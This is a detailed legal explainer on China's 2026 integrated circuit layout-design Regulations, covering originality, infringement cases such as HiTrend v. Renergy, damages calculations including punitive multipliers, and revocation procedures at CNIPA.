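Owners of these chips may find it easier to show originality, because a young field has had little time to settle on standard layouts and fewer arrangements will count as conventional. The declaration also suits them better than the draft version, which required applicants to state the layout's "electronic functions". The final text requires only the functions that correspond to the original areas.

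### Layouts made largely by software or AI

Article 6 protects the creator's "own intellectual work". Programs already place the gates and draw the wires in most digital chips, and an AI tool might choose nearly the whole arrangement. The Regulations do not specify whether such a layout is still the creator's own work.

In its published answers, CNIPA repeats that an application must rest on genuine creative activity, but it does not say how this applies to software or AI. The officials who presented the revision did not address this question, nor do Li, Cui and Huang in their commentaries.

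Under Article 13, a company counts as the creator of a layout if it directed the work, the work followed its intentions and it takes responsibility for the result. This identifies the creator when employees run a design program, but not whether the program's output is intellectual work. Unless officials start to reject program-generated layouts under Article 20, that question will probably remain unresolved until somebody challenges a registered one.

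## When is a similar chip an unlawful copy?

Article 44 of the 2026 Regulations prohibits anyone from exercising the owner's two exclusive rights without permission. These are the rights to reproduce the layout or any original part of it, and to commercially supply the layout, chips that contain it or products with such chips. China's State Council kept both prohibitions from Article 30 of the 2001 Regulations, so judgments under the old rules are still the best guide to how courts will apply the new ones.

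The two prohibitions affect different companies. A factory that makes copied chips for a customer breaches the first by reproducing the layout, even if it never sells a chip under its own name. A wholesaler can breach the second without owning any equipment. A company can breach either one without knowing about the registration, although knowledge matters for buyers and affects how much a copier has to pay.

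### What an owner cannot prevent

Article 37 allows anyone to reproduce a protected layout for personal purposes, or solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching, without paying the owner. Without this exception, photographing a chip layer by layer and rebuilding its layout file could itself be an infringement. The exception does not cover commercial supply, so a laboratory may reconstruct a rival's layout on its own computers but may not sell the file or chips made from it.

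A company that has analysed a layout in this way may also use what it learns to create an original layout. The article leaves open whether the new layout may still contain some of the owner's original parts. On a generous reading, it may if the new layout is original as a whole, so a competitor could keep one clever block and redraw everything else. The exception adds little if the article is read narrowly to exclude any such parts, because a layout without them does not breach Article 44 anyway. It would then mainly reassure engineers that studying a rival's chip does not make their later work unlawful. The Shanghai High People's Court came close to the narrow reading in a case described below.

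Article 37 also allows a company to reproduce a layout it created independently and to sell chips containing that layout, even if it is identical to a registered one. Under patent law, by contrast, an independent inventor can still infringe.

In a 2009 Shenzhen case, the court found no infringement even though the defendant's chip matched 60.46 per cent of the plaintiff's registered layout. The chip was identical to the defendant's own registered layout, for which the defendant had applied on 9 December 2008, eleven weeks before the plaintiff applied. The court treated the defendant's layout as an "existing design". Li Hongjiang, a partner at the law firm Guantao, describes the case in a review of layout disputes under the 2001 Regulations.

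The result may well have been right, but the filing dates alone do not prove it. Because of the two-year filing period, the plaintiff's chip could already have been on sale when the defendant filed. The Regulations also contain no "existing design" defence. A defendant relying on independent creation should have to show how it made the layout, and an early filing date shows only that the layout existed by then.

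Under Article 38, the owner's control over a particular chip ends once the owner, or someone with the owner's permission, has put it on the market, a rule lawyers call exhaustion. A distributor can then resell the chip, and a manufacturer can build it into a washing machine and sell that, without asking or paying the owner again. But buying a genuine chip does not give anyone permission to make more. The article does not specify whether the first sale has to take place in China, which matters to traders who buy genuine chips cheaply abroad and import them.

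Under Article 47, a buyer does not infringe by selling a chip or product that contains an illegally copied layout if it did not know, and had no reasonable grounds to know, about the copying when it acquired the item. Once the buyer receives clear notice of the copying, it may still sell its existing stock and anything it had already ordered, but it must pay the layout's owner a reasonable fee.

Suppose a kettle maker buys control chips from a distributor. The owner of the layout then sends it a letter, enclosing the registration certificate and an expert's comparison of the two chips. That day, the kettle maker has 8,000 chips in its warehouse and another 12,000 on order. It can use and sell all 20,000 for a fee. It owes nothing for the kettles it sold before the letter came, but it will infringe if it orders and sells more of the chips.

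Li Hongjiang reports that Quanxin, a chip seller, successfully used the equivalent defence in a 2014 Guangdong appeal, after arguing that it had bought the disputed chips from another company. The defence covers people who acquire chips or finished products, but not the company that made the copy or a company that bought a stolen layout file and never received a chip. The Regulations do not define "clear notice" or a "reasonable fee", so a vague letter from the owner may not be enough to start the buyer's duty to pay.

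### HiTrend v. Renergy

The most informative judgment on partial copying is *HiTrend v. Renergy*, which the Shanghai High People's Court decided on 23 September 2014. WIPO has published an English account of it. HiTrend, a Shanghai company, completed the layout of the ATT7021AU, a chip that measures electricity consumption, in March 2008 and registered it that year. The registered drawings showed 16 layers.

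Two HiTrend employees, sales manager Chen Qiang and chip designer Zhao Cong, later moved to Renergy, a competitor in Shenzhen, where Chen became general manager. Renergy then released two chips, the RN8209 and the RN8209G. In January 2010 HiTrend bought 100 RN8209G chips from a dealer called Yachuang, and a notary recorded the purchase. HiTrend later sued Renergy and Yachuang for 15 million yuan and a public apology.

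The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which heard the case first, sent the chips to a specialist appraisal centre. HiTrend had claimed several original features, and the appraisers found two matches:

- The first was the arrangement that connects the digital and analogue ground rails. These are the conductors that return current from the chip's digital circuits and from its measuring circuits.
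- The second was the layout of an independent booster circuit, a section of the part that converts measurements into digital numbers.

The appraisers considered both parts original. Neither was a core part of Renergy's chips, and together they took up only a very small area. HiTrend's other claimed features did not match.

Renergy argued that the differences in detail were large enough to make its layouts different. The High Court held that courts should apply a strict standard before finding two layouts identical or substantially similar, because layout designers have limited room for innovation. That principle favoured Renergy. The wiring in the second metal layer differed, as did some connections, rail widths and transistor sizes. But the judges considered these differences minor, because the components and the wires between them still had essentially the same three-dimensional configuration.

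Renergy also argued that the two parts were conventional. HiTrend had shown the court its registration certificate, the appraisers' findings and a decision by the patent office's review board, which had found no reason to grant Renergy's request to revoke the registration. Renergy answered with a circuit diagram and with layouts that differed from HiTrend's on the relevant points. The diagram helped little because it shows which components connect, not where they sit on the chip.

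The reverse-engineering defence failed mainly because Renergy, as Zhao told the court, had not reverse engineered the ATT7021AU chip. Zhao also said that he had seen the chip's layout while he worked at HiTrend. These statements made independent creation very hard to argue.

The judges went further than they needed to and explained that a company may photograph a rival's chip and analyse how its circuits work, since chips with the same function inevitably work in similar ways. But it may not use reverse engineering to copy the layout directly, because copying would save so much time and money that the original designer would lose its advantage. They added that the exception could not help Renergy even if its own layouts were original, which is why the judgment supports the narrow reading of the rule on new layouts.

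The court also relied, less convincingly, on Renergy's having copied to develop a chip for sale, not for analysis or research. If a commercial aim defeated the defence, hardly any chip company could use it, since companies usually study competitors' chips to sell better ones. The judgment makes more sense if the copy that engineers make to study a chip is separated from the copy in the product. The exception covers only the study copy, and the case against Renergy concerned its product.

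Both courts awarded HiTrend 3.2 million yuan, including its reasonable expenses, and ordered Renergy to stop. They rejected HiTrend's other claims, and the orders did not name Yachuang, the dealer. Renergy had refused to hand over its financial records, so the judges relied on its claim, published on its website, that it had sold more than 10 million RN8209 chips. The award comes to about 0.32 yuan per chip, while most of the chips in the seized invoices sold for 4.20 to 5.50 yuan. The total is substantial for two minor blocks but far below what HiTrend had asked for.

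### How small a part can be

The High Court held that the law protects any original part of a layout, whatever its size or role in the chip. It pointed out that Renergy could have used conventional alternatives to both copied parts or developed its own.

Copying only the most difficult 1 per cent of a chip may save more work than copying a large area of routine circuitry, so a minimum percentage would leave some of the hardest design work unprotected. The disadvantage of having no minimum is that companies can end up in court over very small overlaps. The strict standard of similarity reduces that risk, because a small block has few details to compare and a strict court will not easily find a match.

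The protected part must still contain at least two components, because a layout is defined as an arrangement of two or more. In a 2017 case that Li Hongjiang describes, the owner, Tonghuaxin, claimed protection for what it called a cell unit. The Supreme People's Court found that the right did not cover the unit because it was an improvement to a single component.

This could be a problem for the Suzhou company in the previous section, whose declaration covers a power switch made of 24 parallel strips. A copier would argue that the switch is one large transistor. The company would have to persuade the court that the switch is a group of transistors connected by wires, or rely on the combination of the switch and the temperature sensor.

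### Redrawing a layout for another factory

A copied layout often differs from the original because foundries have different design rules. A company that moves a layout to another manufacturing process has to adjust almost all of its shapes. If these adjustments were enough to avoid infringement, a copier could escape liability by using a different foundry from the owner's.

The Shanghai High People's Court did not accept this in *HiTrend*. One of the layers differed because the two companies used different processes, but the judges held that the layouts were substantially similar despite this and the other differences.

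How far this reasoning extends depends on how the company made the new version. The simplest method is to shrink everything. Suppose a copier moves a block from a 180-nanometre process to a 110-nanometre one by multiplying every distance by 0.61. A block 100 micrometres wide becomes 61 micrometres wide, but each transistor keeps the same neighbours. In practice the copier would also have to widen some wires and move some vias, but the result would probably still infringe because it keeps the original configuration.

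Starting again from the netlist is very different, because the layout right covers the arrangement of the gates, not the list of connections between them. If engineers feed the netlist into placement software with the new foundry's standard cells, the software may put every gate somewhere else. The new chip could then do the same job as the old one without reproducing its layout.

The hard cases lie between these two methods, particularly in analogue circuits, which engineers often arrange by hand because small differences in position affect accuracy. An engineer may replace every transistor with one that suits the new process but closely follow the old floor plan. *HiTrend* suggests that judges would disregard the new dimensions and ask whether the components and wires keep the same relative positions. Moving from flat to fin-shaped transistors would change the shapes much more, and it is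 harder to predict how a court would treat that.

### Who has to prove what

To decide whether a chip is an unlawful copy, Chinese courts first need to know what the layout's owner registered. They then identify which parts of the layout are original and compare those parts with the accused chip, according to *The study on layout comparability model of integrated circuits* (2019).

The leading ruling on the first step is Guiding Case 218, which the Supreme People's Court released in December 2023. The court publishes guiding cases "for reference when trying similar cases", as Wininger explains in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases the 39th Batch of Guiding Cases*, but they are not binding precedents in the common-law sense. The court shortened the parties' names to "Saimou" and "Yumou", but the case is almost certainly *Suzhou Saixin v. Shenzhen Yusheng*, appeal No. 490 of 2019.

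The court held that registration does not prove originality. The owner must still reasonably explain why the parts it relies on are original. If the accused company cannot produce enough evidence to rebut that explanation, the court may treat those parts as original.

Dividing the burden of proof this way is sensible. To prove originality completely, an owner would have to show that its layout differs from every conventional design in the industry, and the *HiTrend* judges had already recognised that no owner can do that. They said the accused company would need only one conventional layout that is identical or substantially similar. An obscure earlier chip would not be enough, because its layout was never a conventional design.

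The declaration of originality should help the owner write its explanation, but it should also make that explanation harder to change later. Li Shunde calls it "key statutory documentary evidence" of originality, which probably gives it too much weight. If a registration certificate does not prove originality, the owner's own statement in the same file can hardly do so.

Guiding Case 218 also deals with unclear drawings. Courts generally determine the scope of the right from the copy or drawings that the owner filed. Where these do not show a detail clearly enough, courts may look at the sample chips, provided that the samples are consistent with the drawings. Li Hongjiang had earlier argued for a more limited use of samples. Li reasoned that the law grants protection in return for disclosure, and that because a sample contains the whole chip, relying on it could give owners more protection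 than they had asked for. The court in Case 218 instead considered the purpose of registration to be identifying what the law protects, not disclosing the design to the public.

Owners who apply under the 2026 Regulations may not be able to rely on their samples as much as before. The copy or drawings must now show the original parts clearly. Article 34 makes the copy or drawings decisive and does not mention samples. A court might still use a sample to make out a blurred line, but it has less reason to rely on one when the drawings omit the disputed part.

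The Supreme People's Court's *Abstract of the 2024 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* (2025) includes a more recent ruling that also helps owners. The drawings in that case did not depict the active components themselves, but the court held that the layout could still qualify for protection if the drawings showed how the active components and their connections were arranged in three dimensions.

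For the comparison, a court can consult experts, appoint an appraisal centre or let the parties choose a specialist firm together. A party that agrees to a firm may not be able to replace it later. In the 2009 Shenzhen case, the plaintiff had agreed in writing to accept one firm's conclusions, and the court refused its request for a different firm when the results were unfavourable.

Much of the best evidence about copying is in the accused company's own files, such as early versions of the layout and records of who worked on it. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 rules on evidence in intellectual property cases follow the usual principle that each party has to prove its own claims, so a company that relies on independent creation should expect to have to prove it. The rules also allow a judge to require evidence from a party after considering, among other things, which party holds it. An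 owner who can show two very similar chips and a designer who changed employers has good grounds for asking the judge to do this.

An accused company can also challenge the registration during the infringement suit. In appeal No. 452 of 2025, the Supreme People's Court held that judges may examine whether a layout meets the legal requirements if the defendant disputes this. They will not protect the layout if the evidence shows that the owner applied to register it more than two years after its first commercial exploitation. The ruling appears in the court's annual report on 2025 cases, which the National Law Review translates in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* (2026).

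The defendant therefore does not have to wait for CNIPA to revoke the registration. An old invoice, a dated product catalogue or a shipping record may be enough to defeat the claim, and is much cheaper than an expert comparison of two chips. The case arose under the 2001 Regulations, but Article 26 contains the same two-year limit, so the ruling should still apply.

### Four rivals

Suppose a company in Wuxi registers the layout of a motor-control chip. An amplifier that measures the motor's current takes up 1 per cent of the chip's area. Its components are arranged in an unusual way that keeps noise out of the signal, and the company's declaration of originality names only this amplifier. Most of the rest of the chip is memory, contact pads and control logic from the foundry's catalogue. Four competitors release similar chips.

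A company in Ningbo copies 90 per cent of the Wuxi company's chip but designs its own amplifier. If everything it copied is conventional, it does not infringe the layout right, however similar the two chips look. The Wuxi company could best reply that conventional blocks can form an original combination, and that the Ningbo company copied the way they fit together. This is difficult to argue because the Wuxi company did not claim in its declaration that the chip as a whole was original. The foundry's catalogue and one standard chip with the same general arrangement would probably be enough for the Ningbo company to win. The Wuxi company might still have a trade secret claim if the Ningbo company obtained the layout file from an employee, or a copyright claim if it copied the chip's software.

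A Chengdu company that copies only the amplifier and designs the other 99 per cent of its chip itself would still infringe if the amplifier is original. An expert comparison of the amplifier's layers would be the main evidence against it, and changing the wire widths would not avoid liability. The company's best defence would be to find a textbook or widely used chip that already had the same arrangement, or proof that the Wuxi company applied too late. If it won because the amplifier was not original, and CNIPA later revoked the registration for the same reason, everyone else who copied the amplifier would also be protected.

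A company in Xiamen buys the chip, photographs its layers and extracts the netlist. Its engineers work out why the amplifier is so quiet and then draw a new one. They may use the idea, so the outcome depends on whether they also copied the arrangement. The company should be able to produce its receipts for the chips, its microscope images, its notes on how the circuit works and dated drafts showing how the new layout developed. If the first draft already matches the Wuxi amplifier almost perfectly, the engineers probably traced it, and the receipts will do little to help the company's case.

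A Dalian company that arrives at the same amplifier layout on its own, without ever having seen the Wuxi chip, may make and sell its chip. This is difficult to prove when the two amplifiers are identical. Dated design files from before the Wuxi chip went on sale would be strong evidence. Without them, the judge will want to know whether any Dalian engineer used to work for the Wuxi company and whether the companies shared a design contractor. An unused transistor in the same corner of both amplifiers would also suggest copying, because two teams can independently find the same good arrangement but are unlikely to leave the same unused part in the same place.

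## What does a copier have to pay?

A company that copies a registered layout must stop at once and compensate the owner, but China's State Council set no fine or criminal penalty for the copying itself. In Brazil, some unauthorised commercial uses of a layout are crimes punishable by one to four years' detention, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's 2026 IC Layout-Design Reform and Lessons for Brazil's IP Agenda*.

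A Chinese copier may still commit a crime under another law. If it obtained the layout file from a rival's employee, for example, prosecutors may be able to charge it with infringing a trade secret. A copier that only bought the chip and photographed its layers is much less likely to face a criminal charge.

### Orders to stop

Under Article 45, an owner who cannot settle a dispute by negotiation can sue or ask CNIPA to act. If CNIPA finds infringement, it can order the copier to stop immediately, and can confiscate and destroy the infringing goods. It cannot order the copier to pay damages, but it can mediate over the amount if the parties ask. If mediation fails, the owner has to sue for damages.

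A party that disagrees with CNIPA's decision can challenge it in court. The 2001 Regulations allowed 15 days to sue, while the new text leaves the deadline to other laws. If the copier neither sues in time nor stops, CNIPA can ask a court to enforce the order.

CNIPA can confiscate infringing "products or articles", which clearly includes copied chips. The Regulations do not mention the masks or the layout file, although a copier that keeps them can easily start production again.

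A court can address this problem with a more detailed order. Panawell & Partners' *SPC Released Guiding Cases On Boosting Judicial IP Protection For Technological Innovation* (2026) describes a trade secret case in which the Supreme People's Court approved very specific instructions. A court may require an infringer to destroy the files under court supervision and to notify its staff, suppliers and customers of the order. It may also set in advance what the infringer must pay for each day, month or unit of product if it delays. The ruling concerns trade secrets, but a layout owner could reasonably ask for similar terms, such as the destruction of the masks and a notice to the foundry.

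### How Article 46 sets the amount

Article 46 keeps the measures of damages from the 2001 Regulations and adds a licence-fee calculation and punitive damages:

1. The court starts from the owner's actual loss or the infringer's gain.
2. If these are hard to determine, it sets a reasonable amount by reference to a multiple of the licence fee for the layout.
3. If the infringement was wilful and serious, it may set damages at one to five times the amount from step 1 or 2.
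4. It adds the owner's reasonable expenses for stopping the infringement.

The article does not rank the owner's loss above the copier's gain. The loss is often hard to prove because some customers who bought a cheap copy would never have paid for the original. Using the copier's gain avoids that problem, but most of the evidence of that gain is in the copier's own accounts.

Only gains that result from the infringement count, so a copier that took one small block and designed the rest of the chip itself can argue that most of its profit came from its own work. The Regulations do not specify how to divide the profit.

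The licence fee helps only if one exists, and many owners have never licensed their layouts. Cui points out that the multiple of the fee in step 2 is still meant to compensate the owner, not to punish the infringer. Allowing more than the ordinary fee makes sense because otherwise a copier who lost a lawsuit would pay no more than an honest licensee. Only step 3 is punitive, and it multiplies the amount reached in the earlier steps.

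### Do the court's rules on punitive damages cover layouts?

The Regulations do not define "wilful" or "serious". The Supreme People's Court explains both terms in an interpretation that took effect on 1 May 2026. It is available in English in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages* (2026). The interpretation's preamble names the Patent Law, the Copyright Law and several other statutes, but not the layout Regulations, which the State Council had not yet revised.

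The interpretation almost certainly covers layouts. Article 1 applies to intellectual property generally, and the preamble also cites the Civil Code, which lists layouts as intellectual property. According to the Supreme People's Court's commentary on the previous interpretation, from 2021, some people suggested separate rules for different kinds of intellectual property during the drafting, but the court decided that the conditions for punitive damages should be the same for all of them.

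The Civil Code has allowed punitive damages for intentional and serious infringement of intellectual property since 2021, so owners of layouts could arguably have claimed them before October 2026. But neither the Code nor the 2001 Regulations set a range for the multiplier. Under the 2021 commentary, courts could use the range in the Patent and Copyright Laws for cases that began shortly before those laws' own provisions took effect. An owner suing over older copying of a layout could argue for using that range too, but the argument is weaker because no such provision was pending for layouts. Article 46 sets the range for newer copying.

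### Proving intent

Under Article 6 of the interpretation, a court may infer intent from certain facts unless the defendant produces enough evidence to the contrary. Several of them could easily arise in a dispute over chips:

- The defendant continued after the owner gave it effective notice.
- It had access to the layout as the owner's employee, business partner, licensee or distributor, or during negotiations with the owner.
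- It settled an earlier dispute, promised to stop and then started again.
- It used affiliated companies or hidden ownership to avoid liability.

A design contractor that reuses a client's layout file fits this list well. *HiTrend* fits less well, because the defendant was the new employer of former HiTrend employees, not the employees themselves. A court could still find intent in such a case, since the list is open-ended and judges must also consider the relationship between the two sides.

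A copier that worked from a chip bought on the market may admit the copying but claim it did not know the layout was registered. The owner can counter this claim by sending a letter that identifies the registration and the copied parts. Jiao, in *China's Revised Punitive-Damages Interpretation for IP Disputes*, advises owners to date such letters and keep proof of delivery. A letter may not help with earlier sales, because the interpretation does not specify whether a court should multiply damages only for sales made after the letter.

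### Proving that the infringement was serious

Intent alone is not enough. Under Article 7, judges consider how the infringer acted, how often, for how long, over how wide an area and with what consequences. They must find the infringement serious if the defendant did any of the following:

- infringed again after an administrative punishment or a court judgment;
- refused without good reason to obey a preservation order, which protects evidence or assets, or restrains conduct, while a dispute continues;
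- forged, destroyed or hid evidence;
- made infringement its main business or main source of profit;
- made huge profits from infringement, or seriously damaged the owner's reputation or market share;
- harmed, or risked harming, national or public interests.

Jiao notes that courts "may" find infringement serious in such cases under the 2021 version, but now "shall" do so. The fourth item is particularly dangerous for a start-up with only one product. If that chip contains a copied block, the owner can argue that the company makes its money mainly from infringement, even if it has never copied anything else.

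The rule on repeated infringement also gives owners a reason to consider complaining to CNIPA. If CNIPA confiscates a company's copied chips and the company starts making them again, the owner has a strong argument that the second infringement is serious. An order to stop alone may be less useful, because the company could argue that it was not a punishment.

### The base and the multiplier

The base is the amount that a court multiplies. Under Article 8 of the interpretation, it is the owner's loss or the infringer's gain, or an amount based on the licence fee if those are too hard to calculate. The base excludes the owner's expenses.

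Under Article 9, courts normally use operating profit, but may use sales profit if the defendant makes a business of infringement. Lower courts had been divided over which to use. CMS's *China Released Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages in Intellectual Property* explains that sales profit is usually higher because marketing and administrative costs are not deducted from it.

Suppose a chip sells for 2 yuan. Production costs 1.20 yuan, and marketing and administration cost another 0.40 yuan. The operating profit is 0.40 yuan per chip, but the sales profit is 0.80 yuan, so the profit used to calculate damages would be twice as large for a company that makes a business of infringement. If the court cannot work out a profit margin, it may use the industry average or the owner's margin.

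The multiplier depends on the infringer's degree of fault and the seriousness of the infringement. It does not have to be a whole number, so a court could choose 2.4. Judges must also take into account any fine the infringer has already paid for the same conduct, although the layout Regulations do not provide for fines.

To get punitive damages, the owner must request them and state the amount, the method of calculation and the supporting facts. The owner can add the request until oral argument ends in the first trial. If the request is first made on appeal, the court can only try to mediate it, and rejects it if mediation fails. If the court raises the possibility of punitive damages and the owner still declines to request them, the owner cannot sue for them later over the same facts.

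### A worked example

Suppose the Chengdu company that copied only the Wuxi company's amplifier sold 5 million chips, and the court finds that the copying earned it 0.40 yuan on each. The court chooses a multiplier of 3, and the Wuxi company has spent 300,000 yuan on lawyers, notaries and an expert comparison. What the Chengdu company owes depends on whether the multiplied sum replaces the base or is added to it.

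| | Multiplied sum replaces the base | Multiplied sum is added to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 5 million × 0.40 yuan | 2 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Base × 3 | 6 million yuan | 6 million yuan |
| Damages before expenses | 6 million yuan | 8 million yuan |
| Expenses | 0.3 million yuan | 0.3 million yuan |
| **Total** | **6.3 million yuan** | **8.3 million yuan** |

In its 2021 commentary, the Supreme People's Court treated compensation and punitive damages as separate amounts and added them together, so a multiplier of 1 meant that the infringer paid twice the base. Under that approach, the Chengdu company would owe 8.3 million yuan.

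The 2026 interpretation points to 6.3 million yuan instead. Article 12 limits the total award to five times the base, and only the owner's expenses can be added to that. In this example, the limit is 10 million yuan before expenses. Under the old method, a multiplier of 5 would produce 12 million yuan, or six times the base, which is over the new limit.

Article 12 sets only a maximum, five times the base, and 8 million yuan is below it. In theory, a judge could still add the two sums and stop at that maximum. But then raising the multiplier above 4 would have no effect, although Article 46 of the Regulations allows up to 5. Article 46 also describes one to five times the base as the damages themselves, not as an additional payment. The Patent Law already had similar wording in 2021, when the court still added the sums, so the new limit is stronger evidence than the wording.

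Oddly, a multiplier of 1 now adds nothing to ordinary damages, so the Chengdu company would owe 2.3 million yuan with or without it.

The size of the base can matter more than the choice between these two methods. If the court decided that only a quarter of the 0.40 yuan came from the copied amplifier, the base would fall to 500,000 yuan and the total to 1.8 million. If it found that the company made a business of infringement and used a sales profit of 0.80 yuan, the total would rise to 12.3 million.

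### What the State Council removed from the draft

The December 2024 draft, as translated by National Law Review, would have given owners several tools that the final Regulations omit. One of them, the power to stop infringement before a lawsuit, had been in the Regulations since 2001.

| Tool | 2001 Regulations | December 2024 draft | 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-set award when nothing can be calculated | No | Up to 5 million yuan | No |
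| Order to produce account books | No | Yes | No |
| Order to stop infringement or freeze property before a lawsuit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order to preserve evidence before a lawsuit | No | Yes | No |

The draft included a court-set award with a ceiling of 5 million yuan, but Article 46 of the decree contains neither, and the officials who presented the revision did not mention the clause in CNIPA's published answers. Some commentary still treats the award as part of the law. Wolters Kluwer, for example, mistakenly reports that the ceiling applies if a court cannot establish the loss, the gain or the licence fee.

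The loss of the two provisions on pre-lawsuit orders probably matters little. China's Civil Procedure Law already lets courts preserve evidence, freeze property or restrain a party before a lawsuit in urgent cases, for any type of civil claim. An owner who learns that a copier is about to ship its stock or delete its design files can apply under that law.

Owners can also obtain the accounts through the Supreme People's Court's general rules on evidence, which allow judges to require documents from the party that holds them. In a claim for punitive damages, if the defendant refuses without good reason to produce its books, or produces false ones, Article 10 of the 2026 interpretation allows the court to set the base for those damages from the owner's claim and the available evidence.

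In a software case that Panawell & Partners describe, the Supreme People's Court held that if a party uses violence, threats or other means to stop a court from preserving evidence, judges may assume that the products the court could not secure were infringing. Judges may also consider the obstruction when setting damages. The court stated this rule for intellectual property disputes in general, so it should also apply in layout cases.

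### When nobody can prove a figure

General law does not provide such a clear replacement for the award of up to 5 million yuan that is missing from the layout Regulations. *Intellectual Property 2026*, by Long, Wang and colleagues, describes statutory damages of 500 yuan to 5 million yuan for Chinese intellectual property generally, when no other measure works. A judge who borrowed an amount from another law would need to explain why it applied to layouts.

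A safer option is to estimate the infringer's gain from incomplete evidence. The judges in *HiTrend* did this using the sales figure on Renergy's website, under the 2001 Regulations, which had no court-set award either. The interpretation now makes such estimates easier in punitive cases by letting courts use an average profit margin. For example, if an owner proves from invoices or advertisements that a copier sold about 2 million chips at 3 yuan each, and comparable companies make an operating profit of 10 per cent, the court can set the base at 600,000 yuan.

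That method still requires some evidence of how much the copier sold. An owner who has bought one copied chip from a market stall and has never granted a licence may have nothing from which to calculate damages. The owner can still get an order to stop and should be able to recover reasonable expenses, but the Regulations give the court no obvious basis for awarding much more.

The State Council did not explain why it removed the award. The removal mainly hurts owners with little evidence, but it could help those with somewhat better evidence if judges try harder to calculate the real loss or gain. Courts may multiply an amount calculated this way, whereas Article 8 of the interpretation forbids them to multiply statutory damages. CMS explains that statutory damages already depend on the judge's discretion, so multiplying them would blur the line between compensation and punishment and could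 lead to excessive awards.

### How often courts award punitive damages

Punitive damages are rare in China, but courts are awarding them more often. According to CMS, courts concluded 1,471 intellectual property cases with punitive damages after the 2021 interpretation took effect. In 2025 there were 505 such cases, with total compensation of 1.8 billion yuan, or about 3.6 million yuan per case.

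By comparison, Cao (2026) reports in *China's courts conclude 2.5m IP cases in five years* that first-instance courts finished over 2.5 million intellectual property cases of all kinds from 2021 to 2025. That is roughly one punitive award for every 1,700 cases. The periods do not match exactly, and the 2.5 million includes cases that the owner lost, settled or brought without asking for punitive damages. An owner with a strong claim therefore has a much better chance of a punitive award than this ratio suggests, but the published figures do not show how much better.

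Awards are much larger at the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, which hears appeals in technical cases. China IP Law Update's *Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report* reports 30 cases with punitive damages in 2025, two-thirds more than the year before, and an average award of about 38 million yuan. According to China Daily, the tribunal awarded punitive damages totaling 2.05 billion yuan ($295 million) in 58 cases from its creation in 2019 until January 2026.

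A few very large disputes can raise these averages considerably. Jiao mentions a trade secret case about computer-controlled machine tools in which the court applied a multiplier of 3, and the infringer and its affiliates had to pay about 380 million yuan. If the national total for 2025 includes the tribunal's 30 cases, the other 475 averaged about 1.4 million yuan.

Lawyers who advise owners are enthusiastic about the new rules. Wang (2026), in *Punitive Damages In Intellectual Property Civil Cases*, calls punitive damages "a core litigation tool". Chambers' *Litigation 2025*, a legal guide that predates the new interpretation, is more cautious and attributes the limited use of punitive damages to the difficulty of proving losses, intent and seriousness, high legal costs, and differences between regions. The 2026 interpretation makes some of this proof easier, especially when a defendant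 hides its accounts, but the owner of a layout must first pay for the technical comparison needed to show copying.

Panawell & Partners report that courts concluded 63,971 first-instance civil cases about technical intellectual property in 2025. All of them are counted under patents, plant varieties, trade secrets or technology contracts. Layouts have no category of their own, so the figures provide little information about them.

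## How can a registration be cancelled?

Because CNIPA registers layouts without testing their originality, a copier can register someone else's design. Suppose a company in Hefei buys a rival's new chip, reconstructs the layout and files the drawings under its own name. If the papers are in order, the company receives a certificate and can sue the rival and the rival's distributors. The rival can defend itself by proving in court that it created the layout independently, but its customers may stop buying in the meantime.

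A court may stop sales before the trial. Mondaq's *The IP Court of the SPC Made First Reconsideration Ruling* describes a chip layout case in which the Supreme People's Court upheld an interim order against the accused chips, partly because the sellers were about to deliver them. Such an order protects an honest owner's market, but a dishonest owner could also request one.

CNIPA can revoke a registration, which cancels it. Under Article 31, the right then counts as never having existed, so nobody can have infringed it.

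### From a suggestion to a request

Under the 2001 Regulations, only CNIPA could start a revocation, though outsiders could suggest one. In practice, CNIPA sometimes treated a suggestion much like a request. Li and Pang (2022) describe a case in which a company challenged the layout of the CS3825C image sensor in May 2020. CNIPA held an oral hearing the following April and ruled on the company's arguments one by one.

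But the old rules did not entitle outsiders to any of this. They contained only general principles on revocation, with no specific procedure or standards, so CNIPA's predecessor, the State Intellectual Property Office, began drafting detailed rules in April 2014. Revocation cases were also rare. According to CNIPA's *integrated circuit* (2021), a page on its English website, the office started its first case in 2006 and had accepted eleven in all and concluded five. That count may be several years older than the page, but the office had already registered over 10,000 layouts by the end of 2014.

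Article 30 of the 2026 Regulations lets anyone ask CNIPA to revoke a registration, even someone the owner has never threatened to sue. CNIPA must examine the request and decide "in a timely manner", then notify both sides. Either side may challenge the decision in court, whereas the 2001 text mentioned only the owner's right to sue. CNIPA can still revoke a registration on its own initiative.

### The grounds

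CNIPA must revoke a registration that breaches any of nine articles. The grounds in Articles 20, 23 and 24 are new.

| Article | Ground for revocation |
|---|---|
| 3 | The product is not an integrated circuit, or the design is not a layout, as the Regulations define them |
| 4 | A foreign creator's layout does not qualify for protection in China |
| 6 | The layout is not original |
| 7 | The owner claims an idea, process, operating method or mathematical concept |
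| 17 | The layout was already too old for protection |
| 20 | The application did not rest on genuine creative work, or the applicant falsified something |
| 23 | The drawings lack necessary information or do not show the original parts clearly |
| 24 | The declaration of originality does not properly identify the original areas, design points and functions |
| 26 | The applicant missed the two-year deadline after first commercial exploitation |

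The Hefei company's registration breaches Articles 6 and 20. In the CS3825C case, CNIPA's panel held that a layout is not its creator's own work if it is identical to an existing one that the creator had a chance to see. The rival therefore needs to show that the layouts match and that its own came first. The rival's sales records should prove that the Hefei company could have bought the chip.

Even after revocation, the rival must apply for its own registration within two years of its first sale to get the right. If it has missed that deadline, it could instead sue for ownership of the existing registration, since the Supreme People's Court listed ownership disputes in 2001 among the layout cases that courts accept. This may not help much, because the Hefei company's false application could still be a ground for revocation after the transfer.

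### The procedure at CNIPA

CNIPA set out the old procedure in a 2022 guide. The department that handles patent invalidation notified the owner and set a deadline for a reply. If it revoked the right, it gave its reasons in writing. CNIPA published the decision only after the time to sue had passed or a court had upheld it. Article 30 requires CNIPA to register and announce revocation decisions without specifying when. If the old practice continues, the register may still list a right that CNIPA has already decided to revoke.

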